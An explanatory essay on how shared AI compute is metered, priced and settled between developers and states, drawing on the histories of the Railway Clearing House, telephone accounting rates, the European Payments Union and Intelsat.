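# Metering and settling shared AI compute among developers and states

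## What has to be measured, priced and paid when computing is shared

Shared AI compute is computing capacity that two or more developers or states use. They may own the machines jointly, or one party may own them and rent or lend part of them to the others. Someone has to measure what each party used, calculate what it owes, and collect it. Railways, telephone carriers and scientific computing centres developed ways to do this well before AI developers needed them.

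The machines are accelerators, chips that perform very large numbers of arithmetic operations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and they are usually compared with the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. An accelerator cluster is a set of these chips with links fast enough for them to work on a single job. An H100-equivalent is the quantity of other chips that scores the same as one H100 on a chosen formula. A typical AI data centre has around 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* (Construction Physics). Epoch AI estimates that the world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and that they needed over 10 gigawatts of power (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*).

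Few countries have much AI compute at home. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot count of public cloud sites. Thirteen OECD members hosted public cloud computing fit for training advanced models, four more hosted chips suited only to running finished models, and the rest hosted none. The count recorded which chips each site offered but not how many, and it left out private and government clusters. A government that needs capacity can build its own machine, buy from a cloud company, or secure a share of a machine abroad through a regional partnership.

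Idle capacity is another reason to share. A developer may need thousands of chips for the weeks of a training run and far fewer between runs. China's action plan for interconnecting computing power, *算力互联互通行动计划*, provides for linking public computing resources with different owners and chip designs to raise their utilization.

### The steps of an account

If two states each pay for half of a cluster of 1,000 H100s and send jobs to it from their own laboratories, accounting for its use takes six steps. The states can disagree over any of them.

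The operator first meters use with software on each machine that logs which chips were in use and for how long. It then has to attribute the readings to users, which is easy when a job has a machine to itself but requires a chosen rule when jobs overlap. Suppose two requests share a machine over 20 minutes, one active throughout and the other only for the last ten. If the operator divides each moment equally among the requests active at that moment, the longer request is assigned 15 minutes and the shorter one 5. If it divides the whole period equally, each is assigned 10. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares AI systems by the economic value they yield per unit of energy, uses the moment-by-moment rule and divides start-up time and gaps in the same proportions. Switching to equal shares changed which system came first in one of its two rankings, with outputs, wages and costs all held fixed.

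Charging converts the attributed quantity into an amount owed by applying a price or a weight. Weights matter when the pool holds more than one kind of resource. Slurm, a job scheduler common on scientific clusters, lets an administrator set them. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an hour on one ordinary processor core is billed as 1 unit, an hour's use of a gigabyte of memory as a quarter of a unit, and an hour on an Nvidia A100 as 5 units. A different ratio between the core and GPU weights would move part of the bill from one laboratory to another, even if neither changed what it ran.

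The states next need a record that both can check later, with the user, job, hours, price and date. They then settle the debt in money, in services or by carrying a balance forward, often after netting what they owe each other. If one state owes $300,000 for time on the other's machines and is owed $200,000 for time on its own, it pays only the $100,000 difference.

Lastly, an agreement has to settle who decides billing disputes, on what evidence, and how long a bill stays open to correction. For example, if a network fault ruins ten hours of a 24-hour run, the parties may disagree about whether the laboratory should pay for the full run, because the chips were occupied the whole time but the laboratory got little usable work from them.

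### Units that disagree

Shared compute can be metered in GPU-hours, FLOP, energy or tokens. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved or used for one hour. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, and it is easily confused with FLOPS, the number of such operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares FLOP to a stock and FLOPS to a flow. A machine that runs at one petaFLOPS for a day performs 86,400 petaFLOP. Energy is measured in joules or kilowatt-hours. A token is a piece of text that a language model reads or writes, and sellers of access to finished models usually bill by the token.

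Now let one laboratory reserve all 1,000 H100s for 24 hours. The operator enters 24,000 GPU-hours. To get from there to arithmetic, one needs the chip's peak speed, 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and the share of that peak which the job achieved. Engineers call this share model FLOPs utilisation. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for the training of Llama 3.1, Meta's language model, on H100 clusters, so 40% is a fair figure for a well-run job:

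24,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP

Construction Physics puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have kept these 1,000 chips busy for about 20 months. A job that reaches only 20% of peak, rather than 40%, does half the work in the same time on the pool. The price in the table is Amazon's on-demand rate for a machine with eight H100s, which *Joules-to-GDP* records as $55.04 an hour in July 2026, or $6.88 per GPU-hour with the host's processors and memory included.

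| One day on 1,000 H100s | Job at 40% of peak | Job at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity held | 24,000 GPU-hours | 24,000 GPU-hours |
| Bill at $6.88 per GPU-hour | about $165,000 | about $165,000 |
| Arithmetic done | 3.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Price per 10²¹ FLOP | about $4,800 | about $9,700 |
| Chips' electricity at full rated power | 16,800 kWh | 16,800 kWh |

The electricity row assumes the H100's full rating of 700 watts, and real jobs may draw less. The figure also depends on where the meter is placed. In a sample run in *AIMeter* (2025), the GPU used 57% of the measured energy and the host's processor and memory used the other 43%, excluding cooling. An operator also can't simply calculate energy from FLOP. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) describes an experiment with image-classification models that found little correlation between the two across model designs, but a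 significant one within a single design.

Even FLOP, which looks like the most objective of the four units, is ambiguous in some ways. Nvidia also quotes a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which assumes that the chip can skip half of certain calculations because they involve zeros. Measured against that figure, the job at 40% of peak is at 20%, although it performs the same number of operations. A bare count also lumps 16-bit operations together with 32-bit ones, which are more exact. The hardware also performs some multiplications by zero that the result does not need. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would count them, because the hardware did the work and a narrower rule invites gaming.

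The disagreement gets worse when the pool holds different chips. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market under export limits, has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more and faster memory. Li and colleagues score it at 0.75 of an H100 on a formula that weights five properties of a chip. A state that brings 1,000 H20s to a pool has therefore contributed the equivalent of about 150 H100s by arithmetic speed, or 750 by the formula. The formula's weights are provisional, and published specifications are an unreliable input. The same formula gives AMD's MI300X a score of 1.55 from its specifications, while Li and colleagues report 0.89 from benchmarks on their own platform. Still, arithmetic speed alone seems inadequate for measuring the work of running trained models. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) reports that Epoch AI is adding memory and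 communication between chips to its comparisons for that reason.

Tokens are the unit furthest from the hardware. A large model needs far more arithmetic per token than a small one, so a token count is a poor guide to the computing capacity used unless the model is known. *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges* (Jing, 2026) reports that Google's monthly output rose from about 9.7 trillion tokens to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years. Those two figures are not enough to calculate how many more chips Google was running.

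### Reserved, used and useful

The disagreement over units comes from a disagreement over whether a party should pay for reserved capacity, used capacity or useful work. Reserved capacity is what the operator holds for a user, whether or not anything runs on it. Used capacity is the part on which something ran. Useful work is the calculation or output the user wanted.

The most common measure of use, "GPU utilisation", is crude. Monitoring software reports it as the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) classes it as a measure of activity over time, not of efficiency. In the sample run in *AIMeter*, utilisation averaged about 64% while occupancy of the chip's processing units averaged about 20%. A user billed for "used" hours based on utilisation can therefore be paying mostly for idle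 capacity.

Owners have good reason to prefer a charge on reservations, because they have already bought the chips and the building, and the cost does not fall when a user leaves a machine idle. Users with irregular needs would rather pay only for what they use. Users with well-tuned software gain most from an hourly price, since they get more arithmetic out of each hour, while those with poor software would rather pay by the operation. Some of the loss from low utilisation comes from the user's code and some from slow memory or a congested network, so an hourly price leaves the user to bear the cost of a bad network, while a price per FLOP leaves the operator to bear the cost of bad code.

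Jing reports that the infrastructure firm Zettabyte wants buyers to judge computing by the useful work delivered rather than by hardware specifications or hourly price. Li and colleagues, who work for the Shanghai compute company KunlunMeta, propose a meter for "deliverable" capacity, which reduces a chip's rated capacity to account for network layout, overheating, faults and competing load. Both firms have a commercial interest in these proposals, and KunlunMeta's evidence comes from one site with ten servers. But the gap between rated and usable capacity is real, and the best evidence for it is a study Li and colleagues cite, which covers six months of records from 155,410 GPUs shared by 81 business units at Alibaba. Idle chips were scattered across machines, lacked the ordinary processors they needed, or were in the wrong part of the network for the jobs in the queue. Because of these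 problems and its safety reserves, the company could allocate only 68% of its GPUs, until a scheme named SpotGPU raised the figure to 93%.

If a pool allocates 68% of its chip-hours and charges only for those, it has to set its price about 47% above the average cost of a chip-hour to break even. If it charges members for their reserved shares instead, they pay for the chips they reserve but leave idle.

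### Who keeps the meter, and who can read it

The party that does the metering may gain by misreporting. An operator that sells compute by the hour profits from overstating the hours, and a member that earns credit for contributing machines gains from overstating its contribution. When a regulation depends on the count, a developer may instead gain by understating it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer near that threshold has a reason to report a smaller total. Casper and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a low-compute model on the outputs of a high-compute one and reports only the low-compute model's training.

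Some checks take almost no effort. A pool of 1,000 chips cannot deliver more than 24,000 GPU-hours in a day, so bills that add up to more are wrong. Li and colleagues build this ceiling into their meter. At the Shanghai site, the ceiling was about 42,900 of their units for a 720-hour month, and the operator billed about 33,000. The check catches an operator that pads the total above the ceiling, but not one that moves hours from a favoured user's account to somebody else's, because the total still fits. Li and colleagues also propose surprise tests for machines whose owners claim too much, frequent enough and with penalties high enough that overclaiming loses money on average. The scores themselves must still be taken on trust, and KunlunMeta's come largely from internal benchmarks that an outsider cannot recompute from published specifications.

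A more detailed record is an obvious remedy, but usage records reveal what a user is building. Suppose a rival sees only a daily entry of 24,000 GPU-hours for 60 consecutive days. The rival can guess that this was a single long training run and, assuming 40% of peak performance, estimate that it used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Electricity use can also reveal the type of job. Li and colleagues cite work that distinguished training, inference (running finished models) and non-AI jobs on Nvidia's H200 with 97% accuracy, using only external power readings.

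More detailed records expose more information. The design for China's compute-sharing nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, includes a security monitoring system that gathers business information in real time from computing providers, platforms, schedulers and applications. Casper and colleagues recommend giving regulators an itemised report of each activity, its purpose and how its compute total was calculated. They concede that handing over such material creates a security risk. That risk may be tolerable between a company and its own government, but less so between two states that compete in AI, because the report would give each state much of the information it most wants about the other.

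### Standards in 2026

As of December 2026, there is no general standard for accounting for compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made the same point in an undated essay. Companies keep their books by common accounting principles, it noted, so outsiders can compare and audit them, but each large user of compute has built its own tracking. In 2025 Casper and colleagues knew of only two open sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and one in draft from the European Commission. Both cover what a developer should count towards a model's total compute, and neither was written to settle debts between users.

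Parts of a standard have appeared since. China has gone furthest on metering. Its national standard GB/T 47514-2026 took effect on 1 November 2026. As Li and colleagues describe it, the standard covers ways to measure computing at rest and in operation and to convert different chips to a common scale. Their description does not mention prices, settlement or disputes. Chinese standards bodies opened 12 further projects in January, including one on "computing power measurement and billing". All 12 were still drafts in April, according to SESEC's *China's National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards*. The International Telecommunication Union's *Set of parameters for monitoring computing power network* (2026), a recommendation in force since April, deals with monitoring.

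The most developed text on billing is FOCUS, a common format for technology bills from the FinOps Foundation, an association for people who manage cloud spending. Version 1.3 deals with splitting the cost of shared resources (FinOps Foundation, *Introducing FOCUS 1.3*, 2025). Version 1.4, released in June 2026, ties usage records to invoices and includes rules for corrections (Alpay and Cowsert, *Introducing FOCUS 1.4*, 2026). Alpay and Cowsert expect version 1.5 to add tokens, and later versions to cover data centres and AI spending more broadly. Customers can read a FOCUS bill and compare it with another provider's, but they still have to take the provider's word for the quantities.

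*Verifiable Usage Accounting for Internet of Agents* (Li, 2026) proposes a common format for usage records and the evidence supporting them, for when AI agents use models and computing across organisational boundaries. It is a first draft, dated May 2026, and does not have the status of a standard. States that share a cluster today therefore have to write most of the accounting rules into their own agreement, including the weight given to each chip and the deadline for contesting a bill.

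## Clearing accounts between railways, telephone carriers and states, 1842 to the 1990s

In the 1830s, goods crossing between British railway companies' lines had to change wagons at the boundary, and passengers had to buy a new ticket. Customers pressed for one ticket and one wagon for the whole journey. But when one company collected the whole fare, it owed a share to every other company on the route, and the companies fought over the shares. Turnip Rail's *Spotlight On* (2010), a post on a railway history blog, traces the quarrels to the companies' distance tables, which gave different mileages between the same stations. The companies also kept their books in different forms, so even two honest accounts of the same traffic were hard to compare.

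Nine companies founded the Railway Clearing House in London on 2 January 1842 to calculate the shares and settle the debts. George Carr Glyn, who backed the idea, was a railway chairman and a banker, and London's bankers already had a clearing house for what they owed each other. A committee with one delegate from each company ran the office. Members paid £5 a year for each station they owned, plus a levy that rose with the receipts the office handled for them. Membership was voluntary, and the Great Western Railway stayed out until the 1860s.

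### Dividing a railway charge

The Clearing House divided most receipts by distance. *The Railway Clearing House*, a 1935 article in Railway Wonders of the World, gives the example of a ten-ton load that travels from Bristol to Southampton over three companies' lines for £10. The customer pays half at Bristol and half at Southampton. The Clearing House first sets aside £1.17, in decimal money, for each of the two companies that handle the goods at a terminal, then divides the remaining £7.67 by mileage.

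| Company | Miles | Terminal handling | Share by mileage | Total due | Cash already taken | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, Midland and Scottish | 10 | £1.17 | £0.77 | £1.93 | £5.00 | pays £3.07 |
| Somerset and Dorset Joint | 30 | none | £2.30 | £2.30 | none | receives £2.30 |
| Southern | 60 | £1.17 | £4.60 | £5.77 | £5.00 | receives £0.77 |

Under this rule, companies earned the same for a mile of expensive track as for a mile of cheap track, although they could agree on exceptions such as a fixed toll per ton. The rule's advantage was that it required little information beyond the charge and the distances. The Clearing House ended disputes over the distances in 1853 by publishing its own tables.

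### An independent count at the junctions

The figures for each charge came from the companies, and a company that reported less than it had collected could keep the difference. The Clearing House therefore required both the sending and receiving stations to list every consignment daily, the sender on a form printed in black and the receiver on one printed in red. Clerks in London compared the two. At the end of the 1840s about 30% of the items disagreed, by a few pence to a few pounds, and in one month the office sent out 7,000 queries. With so many errors, no company could have settled from its own books alone, even if all of them were honest.

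Each station numbered its passenger tickets in sequence, and staff at the destination collected them and sent them to the Clearing House in London. The Clearing House could then catch a company that had left a sold ticket out of its returns.

Wagons posed a harder problem, because their owners could not see them on other companies' lines. A company that used another's wagon owed a fee for each mile the wagon travelled and a charge, called demurrage, for each day it kept the wagon. The owner relied on the borrower to report the miles and days, and the borrower paid less if it understated them.

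From 1847 the Clearing House employed "number takers" to stand at the junctions between companies' lines. They wrote down the number of every wagon, carriage and tarpaulin that crossed and sent a report to London each day. Stations also reported the arrival and departure of other companies' vehicles. The office could combine the two sets of reports to trace a wagon's route and work out how long each company had held it. In 1848 the traffic came to 443,604 loaded wagons and 267,228 that went back empty. The loaded wagons' journeys involved three companies on average.

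The number takers were close to an independent meter, since all the members paid for them and none employed them directly. But they could record only what was visible from the trackside, which was the vehicle and the time. The office still depended on the stations for weights and charges. The equivalent on a shared cluster would be a log of which chips each party held and when, kept by someone paid by all the parties. They could use it to settle disputes about hours, but not about how much useful work the chips did.

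The arrangement also gave the Clearing House detailed knowledge of its members' business, because its files recorded what moved between every pair of stations. Each company's monthly statement covered only the traffic to and from its own stations, so members knew much less about each other.

### Getting the railways to pay

Companies had to pay the balance that the Clearing House first declared, and the office corrected any mistakes in the following month's account, so a dispute over one consignment could not hold up payment for the rest. After 21 days the office charged 6% interest on unpaid balances and passed it on to the companies that were owed the money. Some companies still paid late, and the Clearing House could not sue them until Parliament gave it that right in 1850. According to Railway Wonders of the World, the companies paid promptly from then on.

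Checking everything was expensive. The office had 110 clerks at the end of the 1840s and, by Turnip Rail's figures, 2,000 by 1900. By 1935 it handled as many as three million goods transactions every six months. About three quarters of them were small, and the office had stopped dividing these individually and instead pooled them and shared out the total by an agreed formula. Where ticket sales between two stations came to £3 or less in a month, it divided the money in the proportions found in four sample months. A compute pool that runs many short jobs could save work in the same way if its members would accept a small error in each bill.

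The railways also learned to settle in wagons instead of money. Under the old rules a borrower sent each wagon home empty, so two companies might hand back each other's empties at the same junction on the same day. The First World War made this waste unacceptable, and from January 1917 a company could load any empty wagon with a capacity of up to twelve tons, whoever owned it. The Clearing House used the junction records to find which companies had received more wagons than they had passed on, and every three days it told them to return the excess as empties. Air forces that trade flying hours settle their accounts in a similar way. The railway scheme required the companies to treat wagons as interchangeable, which is harder to do with AI chips.

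### Telephone minutes at half the agreed rate

International telephone carriers managed without a clearing house. For most of the twentieth century almost every country had a single carrier for foreign calls, and each pair of carriers kept an account between themselves. Stern and Kelly (1997), in *Liberalization and Reform of International Telecommunication Settlement Arrangements*, explain the usual method. The two carriers negotiate an accounting rate, which is a price for handling one minute of calls between them. The carrier whose customer places a call pays the other carrier half of that rate for delivering it. At the end of the month or quarter they compare the minutes that went each way and settle only the difference:

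payment = (minutes sent − minutes received) × accounting rate ÷ 2

At an accounting rate of $1.00 a minute, a carrier owes 50 cents for each minute it sends. If carrier A sends 10 million minutes to carrier B and receives 6 million, A owes $5 million and B owes $3 million. A pays the difference of $2 million, which is 50 cents for each of the 4 million extra minutes it sent. The prices the carriers charge their own customers are not part of the calculation.

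The method took little work to run. Neither carrier had to show the other its costs, and both could count the same minutes because each call left one network and entered the other. Carriers with roughly equal traffic could even stop exchanging accounts, as several in southern Africa did under an arrangement known as "sender keeps all".

Under this formula, two carriers that exchange equal minutes owe each other nothing at any accounting rate, so they can agree on a price far above cost without harm to either. But once one carrier sends more minutes than the other, it pays the inflated price on every extra minute.

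Americans placed more international calls than they received, and the gap grew from 51 million minutes in 1975 to 8.6 billion in 1995. In 1995, US carriers paid out $5.1 billion more than they took in, with 17% of the deficit going to Mexico. Stern and Kelly report that the deficit rose by $3.3 billion between 1990 and 1995, even though the average US accounting rate fell by 43%. India's carrier, VSNL, received over $300 million from US carriers in 1996. FCC (1998), a decision of the US Federal Communications Commission, attributes this to high rates combined with a growing imbalance in minutes.

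Part of the imbalance had social causes. For example, calls from the United States were cheaper, and immigrants there tended to be richer than their relatives at home. Another part came from the rule that assigned each call to the country that placed it. With a "callback" service, a customer in a country with expensive calls could signal a number in the United States and have the call placed from there, so the minutes counted as American. Carriers also routed calls through a third country that had a lower accounting rate with the destination. Both practices changed what the meters recorded, even if the meters were perfectly accurate.

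The carriers receiving the payments had little reason to help. Stern and Kelly point out that a carrier with an imbalance in its favour had every interest in keeping or increasing it. Many also used the income to subsidise other telephone services.

### The American price cap of 1997

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) acted in August 1997, arguing in *International Settlement Rates* (1997) that at least 70% of the $5.4 billion deficit for 1996, or about $3.8 billion, was payment above cost. Americans paid an average of 88 cents a minute for international calls and 13.5 cents for domestic long-distance calls, although the facilities for both cost almost the same. The FCC conceded that weak competition between US carriers explained some of the difference.

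The order set upper limits, called benchmarks, on the settlement rates US carriers could pay: $0.15 a minute for upper-income countries, $0.19 for middle-income countries and $0.23 for lower-income ones. The FCC had no reliable data on what it cost foreign carriers to deliver a call, so it based the limits on their published prices and accepted that the limits would still be well above cost. It could impose a stricter limit of $0.08, the rate US carriers were already paying Sweden, on some routes if it found that carriers were distorting competition. US carriers had one year to renegotiate with upper-income countries and up to five years with countries that had fewer than one telephone line per 100 people.

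Foreign carriers objected to the FCC's approach as well as to the prices. Japan's international carrier complained in KDD (1997) that the proposal limited what foreign carriers could charge without specifying a rate for the American side, and argued that rates should be based on multilateral agreement. Philippine parties disputed the FCC's jurisdiction, which the FCC reaffirmed in a decision summarised in the Federal Register (1999). The FCC replied that its rules bound only US carriers. That was formally true, but limiting what US carriers could pay also limited what foreign carriers could receive. The FCC had some grounds for impatience, because members of the International Telecommunication Union had adopted a recommendation in 1992 that called for cost-based rates within five years, and it had had little effect.

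Settlement rates had fallen under the benchmarks by 2004, but the FCC still found them above cost on most routes (Federal Register, 2004).

Two states that share compute could make the same mistake. If they use each other's machines equally, they can agree on an inflated price per GPU-hour without either losing money. If one later uses more than the other, it will want the price lowered, but the other will by then be profiting from the inflated price.

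### Netting a circle of debts

The telephone carriers netted their debts in pairs. With three or more parties, that can miss most of the possible saving. Suppose laboratory A owes laboratory B 100 hours on an H100, B owes laboratory C 80, and C owes A 70. The gross debts come to 250 hours. No two laboratories owe each other in both directions, so netting in pairs cancels nothing. Netting across the whole group cancels most of it:

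| Laboratory | Owes | Is owed | After netting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 70 | pays 30 |
| B | 80 | 100 | receives 20 |
| C | 70 | 80 | receives 10 |

A pays 30 hours, of which B gets 20 and C gets 10. The other 220 hours of debt disappear.

This works only if all three debts are measured in the same kind of hour. Suppose the 80 hours that B owes C are for time on the slower H20. If the group counts each as 0.75 of an H100-hour, the score from Li and colleagues' formula, the debt shrinks to 60 hours, and C ends up owing 10 hours overall instead of being owed 10. If it converts by arithmetic speed, each hour counts as 0.15, the debt is only 12 hours, and C ends up owing 58. A's net debt is 30 hours in every case, so B gains whatever C loses. The members would do well to agree on the conversion before they know who will be in debt.

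They also need an agent to see all three debts, collect A's 30 hours and distribute them. Each laboratory can calculate its own net position, but A cannot tell from its own books how to divide the hours between B and C. The agent learns how much each laboratory uses the others' machines, although cryptographic methods can now calculate the net figures without revealing the underlying debts.

Netting also changes who loses if a member defaults. C never lent A anything, and before netting it owed A 70 hours. After netting, C is due 10 of the hours that A must supply, and may lose them if A drops out of the pool. A group that nets therefore needs a limit on each member's debt and a rule about who covers a default.

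### The European Payments Union

European governments built a netting scheme with both of these in 1950. After the Second World War, few of their currencies were freely exchangeable, and gold and dollars were scarce. Most countries had tried to balance their trade with each partner separately, so they could not use a surplus with Belgium, for example, to pay for imports from Germany. This limited trade between any two countries to what the weaker one could afford.

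Eighteen countries set up the European Payments Union and appointed the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel bank that serves central banks, as its agent. Waters, who headed the payments division of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), the intergovernmental body that ran the union, describes the monthly routine in *The European Payments Union* (1954). At the end of each month, every central bank reported its balance with each of the others to the BIS. The BIS added up each country's surpluses and deficits and replaced them with a single debt to the union or a single claim on it. It kept the accounts in a unit with a fixed gold value, equal to one US dollar.

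The union also netted balances over time. Each country's position was its cumulative balance since the union began, so a surplus in June offset a deficit from March and reversed the payments made for that deficit.

Each country had a quota roughly in line with its share of trade within Europe. The quota limited the credit a country could draw automatically when in deficit and had to give when in surplus. Within the quota, a country settled partly in credit and partly in gold or dollars, in proportions that depended on how much of the quota it had used. A country at its full quota had settled 60% of its balance in credit and 40% in gold. Under the OEEC's *Agreement on the establishment of a European Payments Union* (1950), a country had to pay any deficit beyond its quota entirely in gold, unless the member governments decided otherwise.

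Suppose the three laboratories adopt the same rules, with cash in place of gold and a quota of 300 hours each, and their debts follow the same pattern every month. A's deficit grows by 30 hours a month and reaches the quota after ten months. By then A has paid cash for 120 hours and owes the pool 180 on credit. From the eleventh month it pays cash for all 30 hours. A laboratory with unusually heavy use in one quarter could borrow most of the hours it needed and repay them later, while one that always used more than it contributed would soon have to pay cash for the whole excess.

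Countries also needed credit within each month. The agreement required members to supply one another with their own currencies between settlements without asking for gold. No country had to keep lending once its surplus and these advances together reached its quota.

The United States put in $350 million as working capital to let the union meet its obligations and to give its creditors some security. If a member could not pay the gold it owed, the OEEC could recommend that the United States lend or give it the dollars. A pool of compute users may well lack such a wealthy outside backer.

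In the first three years, the monthly balances between pairs of countries totalled about $20 billion. Each balance was what remained after the two countries had offset their payments to each other, so the underlying trade was larger. Waters reports that further offsetting took care of about 75% of the $20 billion, which left roughly $5 billion to settle in credit and gold. The 75% appears to combine netting between countries with netting over time, so a single month's netting would probably save less. A compute pool in which the same members always borrow would also save less.

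### Members that stay in debt or in credit

Quotas helped countries with temporary deficits more than those with persistent ones. France had its first monthly surplus in two years in July 1954. By the end of that year, even after recovering some of its gold through later surpluses, it had paid 351.3 million units in gold for deficits beyond its quota, according to *Organization for European Economic Cooperation*, a summary of the union's monthly statements.

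Germany, the chief creditor in 1954, had the opposite problem. A country with a steady surplus received part of it as credit with the union, and could use that credit only to cover deficits with other members. Waters warned that countries with large surpluses inside the union could not use them to pay what they owed outside it, above all in dollars, and thought this was inherent in any regional scheme. Laboratory B would have the same problem, because it gains 20 hours a month on A's machines but can't pay its electricity bill with them. It would also be lending in a unit that loses value, since an hour on an H100 is worth less each time a better chip comes out.

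The agreement had no automatic rule for surpluses beyond the quota, so a managing board of seven financial experts, who sat in a personal capacity, proposed terms for each case. The board also examined the finances of countries in trouble and could recommend changes to their economic policies. Governments had to give it far more information than the monthly balances contained. A state that overdrew its account in a compute pool might likewise have to explain what it wanted the compute for, and might find its AI plans harder to share than its trade figures.

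According to the BIS's own history, the union gradually reduced the share of each balance that countries could leave on credit. At the end of 1958, European governments made their currencies convertible for trade. Creditors could then be paid in money they could spend elsewhere, so the governments dissolved the union. Most states that might pool compute today already have such money, so they have a reason to settle in compute hours only if they can't pay cash or would rather not.

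## Shared satellites and military aircraft, from 1964

Railways and telephone carriers owned their own networks and settled accounts only for the traffic that crossed between them. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia formed Intelsat to buy and jointly own communications satellites and the equipment to control them. Each member put up part of the money. Members built their own earth stations to send and receive calls and broadcasts. The first satellite went into orbit in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent.

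When countries own satellites jointly, one may pay for a fifth of them and later account for a twentieth of the traffic, while another uses capacity that its partners paid for. To correct this, Intelsat made its members buy and sell shares among themselves every year, so that each member's share of the investment matched its share of the use.

### Resetting the shares

The rules are in Intelsat's Operating Agreement (1971), which each member government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed alongside the main treaty. Under these rules, use is a sum of money. Intelsat's board chose a unit for each kind of service and set a price per unit, and everyone who bought that kind of service paid the same price. To find a member's use, Intelsat took the charges the member owed for the six months before the reset and divided them by the number of days for which it owed them. The member's new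 share was its fraction of the total:

share = member's average daily charge ÷ sum of all members' average daily charges

Adding up charges conveniently combines telephone circuits with television broadcasts, because prices act like the weights in a cluster's billing software. A higher price for television would therefore shift ownership towards the countries that broadcast most. Intelsat averaged charges by day, so a member that had started only four months earlier counted at its full rate, but charges for fewer than 90 days did not count. Even a member that used nothing had a share of at least 0.05%.

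Intelsat reset the shares on 1 March each year, and again whenever a member joined or left. Members whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell:

payment = (new share − old share) × net value of Intelsat's assets

The net value was the assets' original cost minus accumulated depreciation and Intelsat's debts. The board adjusted it if Intelsat had so far paid members too much or too little for the use of their money.

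Suppose the net value is $400 million. Member A, which has been paying $5 million a year in charges, doubles its use, and everyone else's use stays the same.

| | Charges per year, before | Share before | Charges per year, after | Share after | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | $5m | 5.00% | $10m | 9.52% | pays $18.1m |
| Member B | $20m | 20.00% | $20m | 19.05% | receives $3.8m |
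| All others | $75m | 75.00% | $75m | 71.43% | receive $14.3m |

A's share does not quite double, because its own growth raises the total. A could ask for a smaller share, as low as its old 5%, but Intelsat would grant the request only to the extent that other members volunteered to take more.

### Where the charges went

Intelsat used its revenue first to cover running costs and then to fund any operating reserve the board thought necessary. Next it repaid members an amount of their capital equal to the year's depreciation, divided in proportion to their shares. After paying any money due to former members, it distributed the rest as a return on capital. The board had to set the rate of return as close as possible to the market cost of money, with an allowance for risk.

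In the example, total charges now come to $105 million. Suppose $35 million covers running costs, $40 million repays capital and $30 million goes to the return. A pays $10 million in charges and gets back 9.52% of the other $70 million, or about $6.7 million. Its net cost is about $3.3 million, which is the same 9.52% share of the running costs. If the board doubled every price and paid out the extra revenue, A would pay $20 million and get back about $16.7 million, so its net cost would not change.

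Unlike the telephone carriers, a member whose share matched its use therefore had nothing to gain or lose from an inflated price. Customers that were not members lacked this protection, because they paid the full price and got nothing back. A growing member was also exposed until the next reset. In the meantime, A would pay charges on its doubled use but collect returns on a 5% share, at a net cost of $6.5 million a year.

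Independent auditors examined the accounts every year, and any member could inspect them. Intelsat also sent every member the results of each reset, which showed how much of the system the others used. The results gave usage as a single average over six months, so they revealed far less than a daily log would.

Intelsat owed a departing member its share of the net value, minus unpaid bills and its part of committed spending. It paid in instalments, normally over the period in which the remaining members recovered their capital. A member could leave without losing its investment, and the others did not have to sell a satellite to pay it.

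### Votes in proportion to use

Each member's votes also depended on its use of the system. In 1964 there was no satellite traffic to measure, so the founders estimated each member's use from its international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because of its calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) reports that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and that the rules kept it above 50% however many countries joined. Important decisions needed a further 12.5% of the votes from other members. For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

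The United States was the largest user of the system, and an American company, Comsat, managed it. The other founders accepted all this partly because they could not yet build a rival and partly because the United States had promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent treaty, which took effect in 1973, Comsat gave up management during a transition that ended in 1979, after about 15 years of running the shared equipment.

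The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), kept the link between votes and use but weakened it. Votes were based only on international traffic and on domestic traffic that crossed seas, foreign territory or exceptional natural barriers. No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the others divided any excess equally. If the board was not unanimous, a substantive decision needed either four governors with two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however many votes they held. A member with 40% could block a proposal under the first rule, but it could still pass under the second if all but two of the other governors supported it.

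### Privatisation in 2001

Governments privatised Intelsat in 2001. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this largely to the loss of support from richer governments. Domestic satellite systems had begun to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over most of its telephone business in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices on the busy routes where it faced competition. It had to charge all customers the same rate for the same service, so poorer countries got the lower prices too, even where they had no alternative. The United States also no longer had its Cold War motive of using a global system to win influence.

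A compute pool with a single price could lose its largest members in the same way. If a cloud company offers them cheaper compute hours, they can leave, and the members with no other supplier have to cover the fixed costs. Intelsat's intergovernmental side survives as ITSO, whose annual report lists 149 member states (ITSO, 2025), but a private company owns the satellites.

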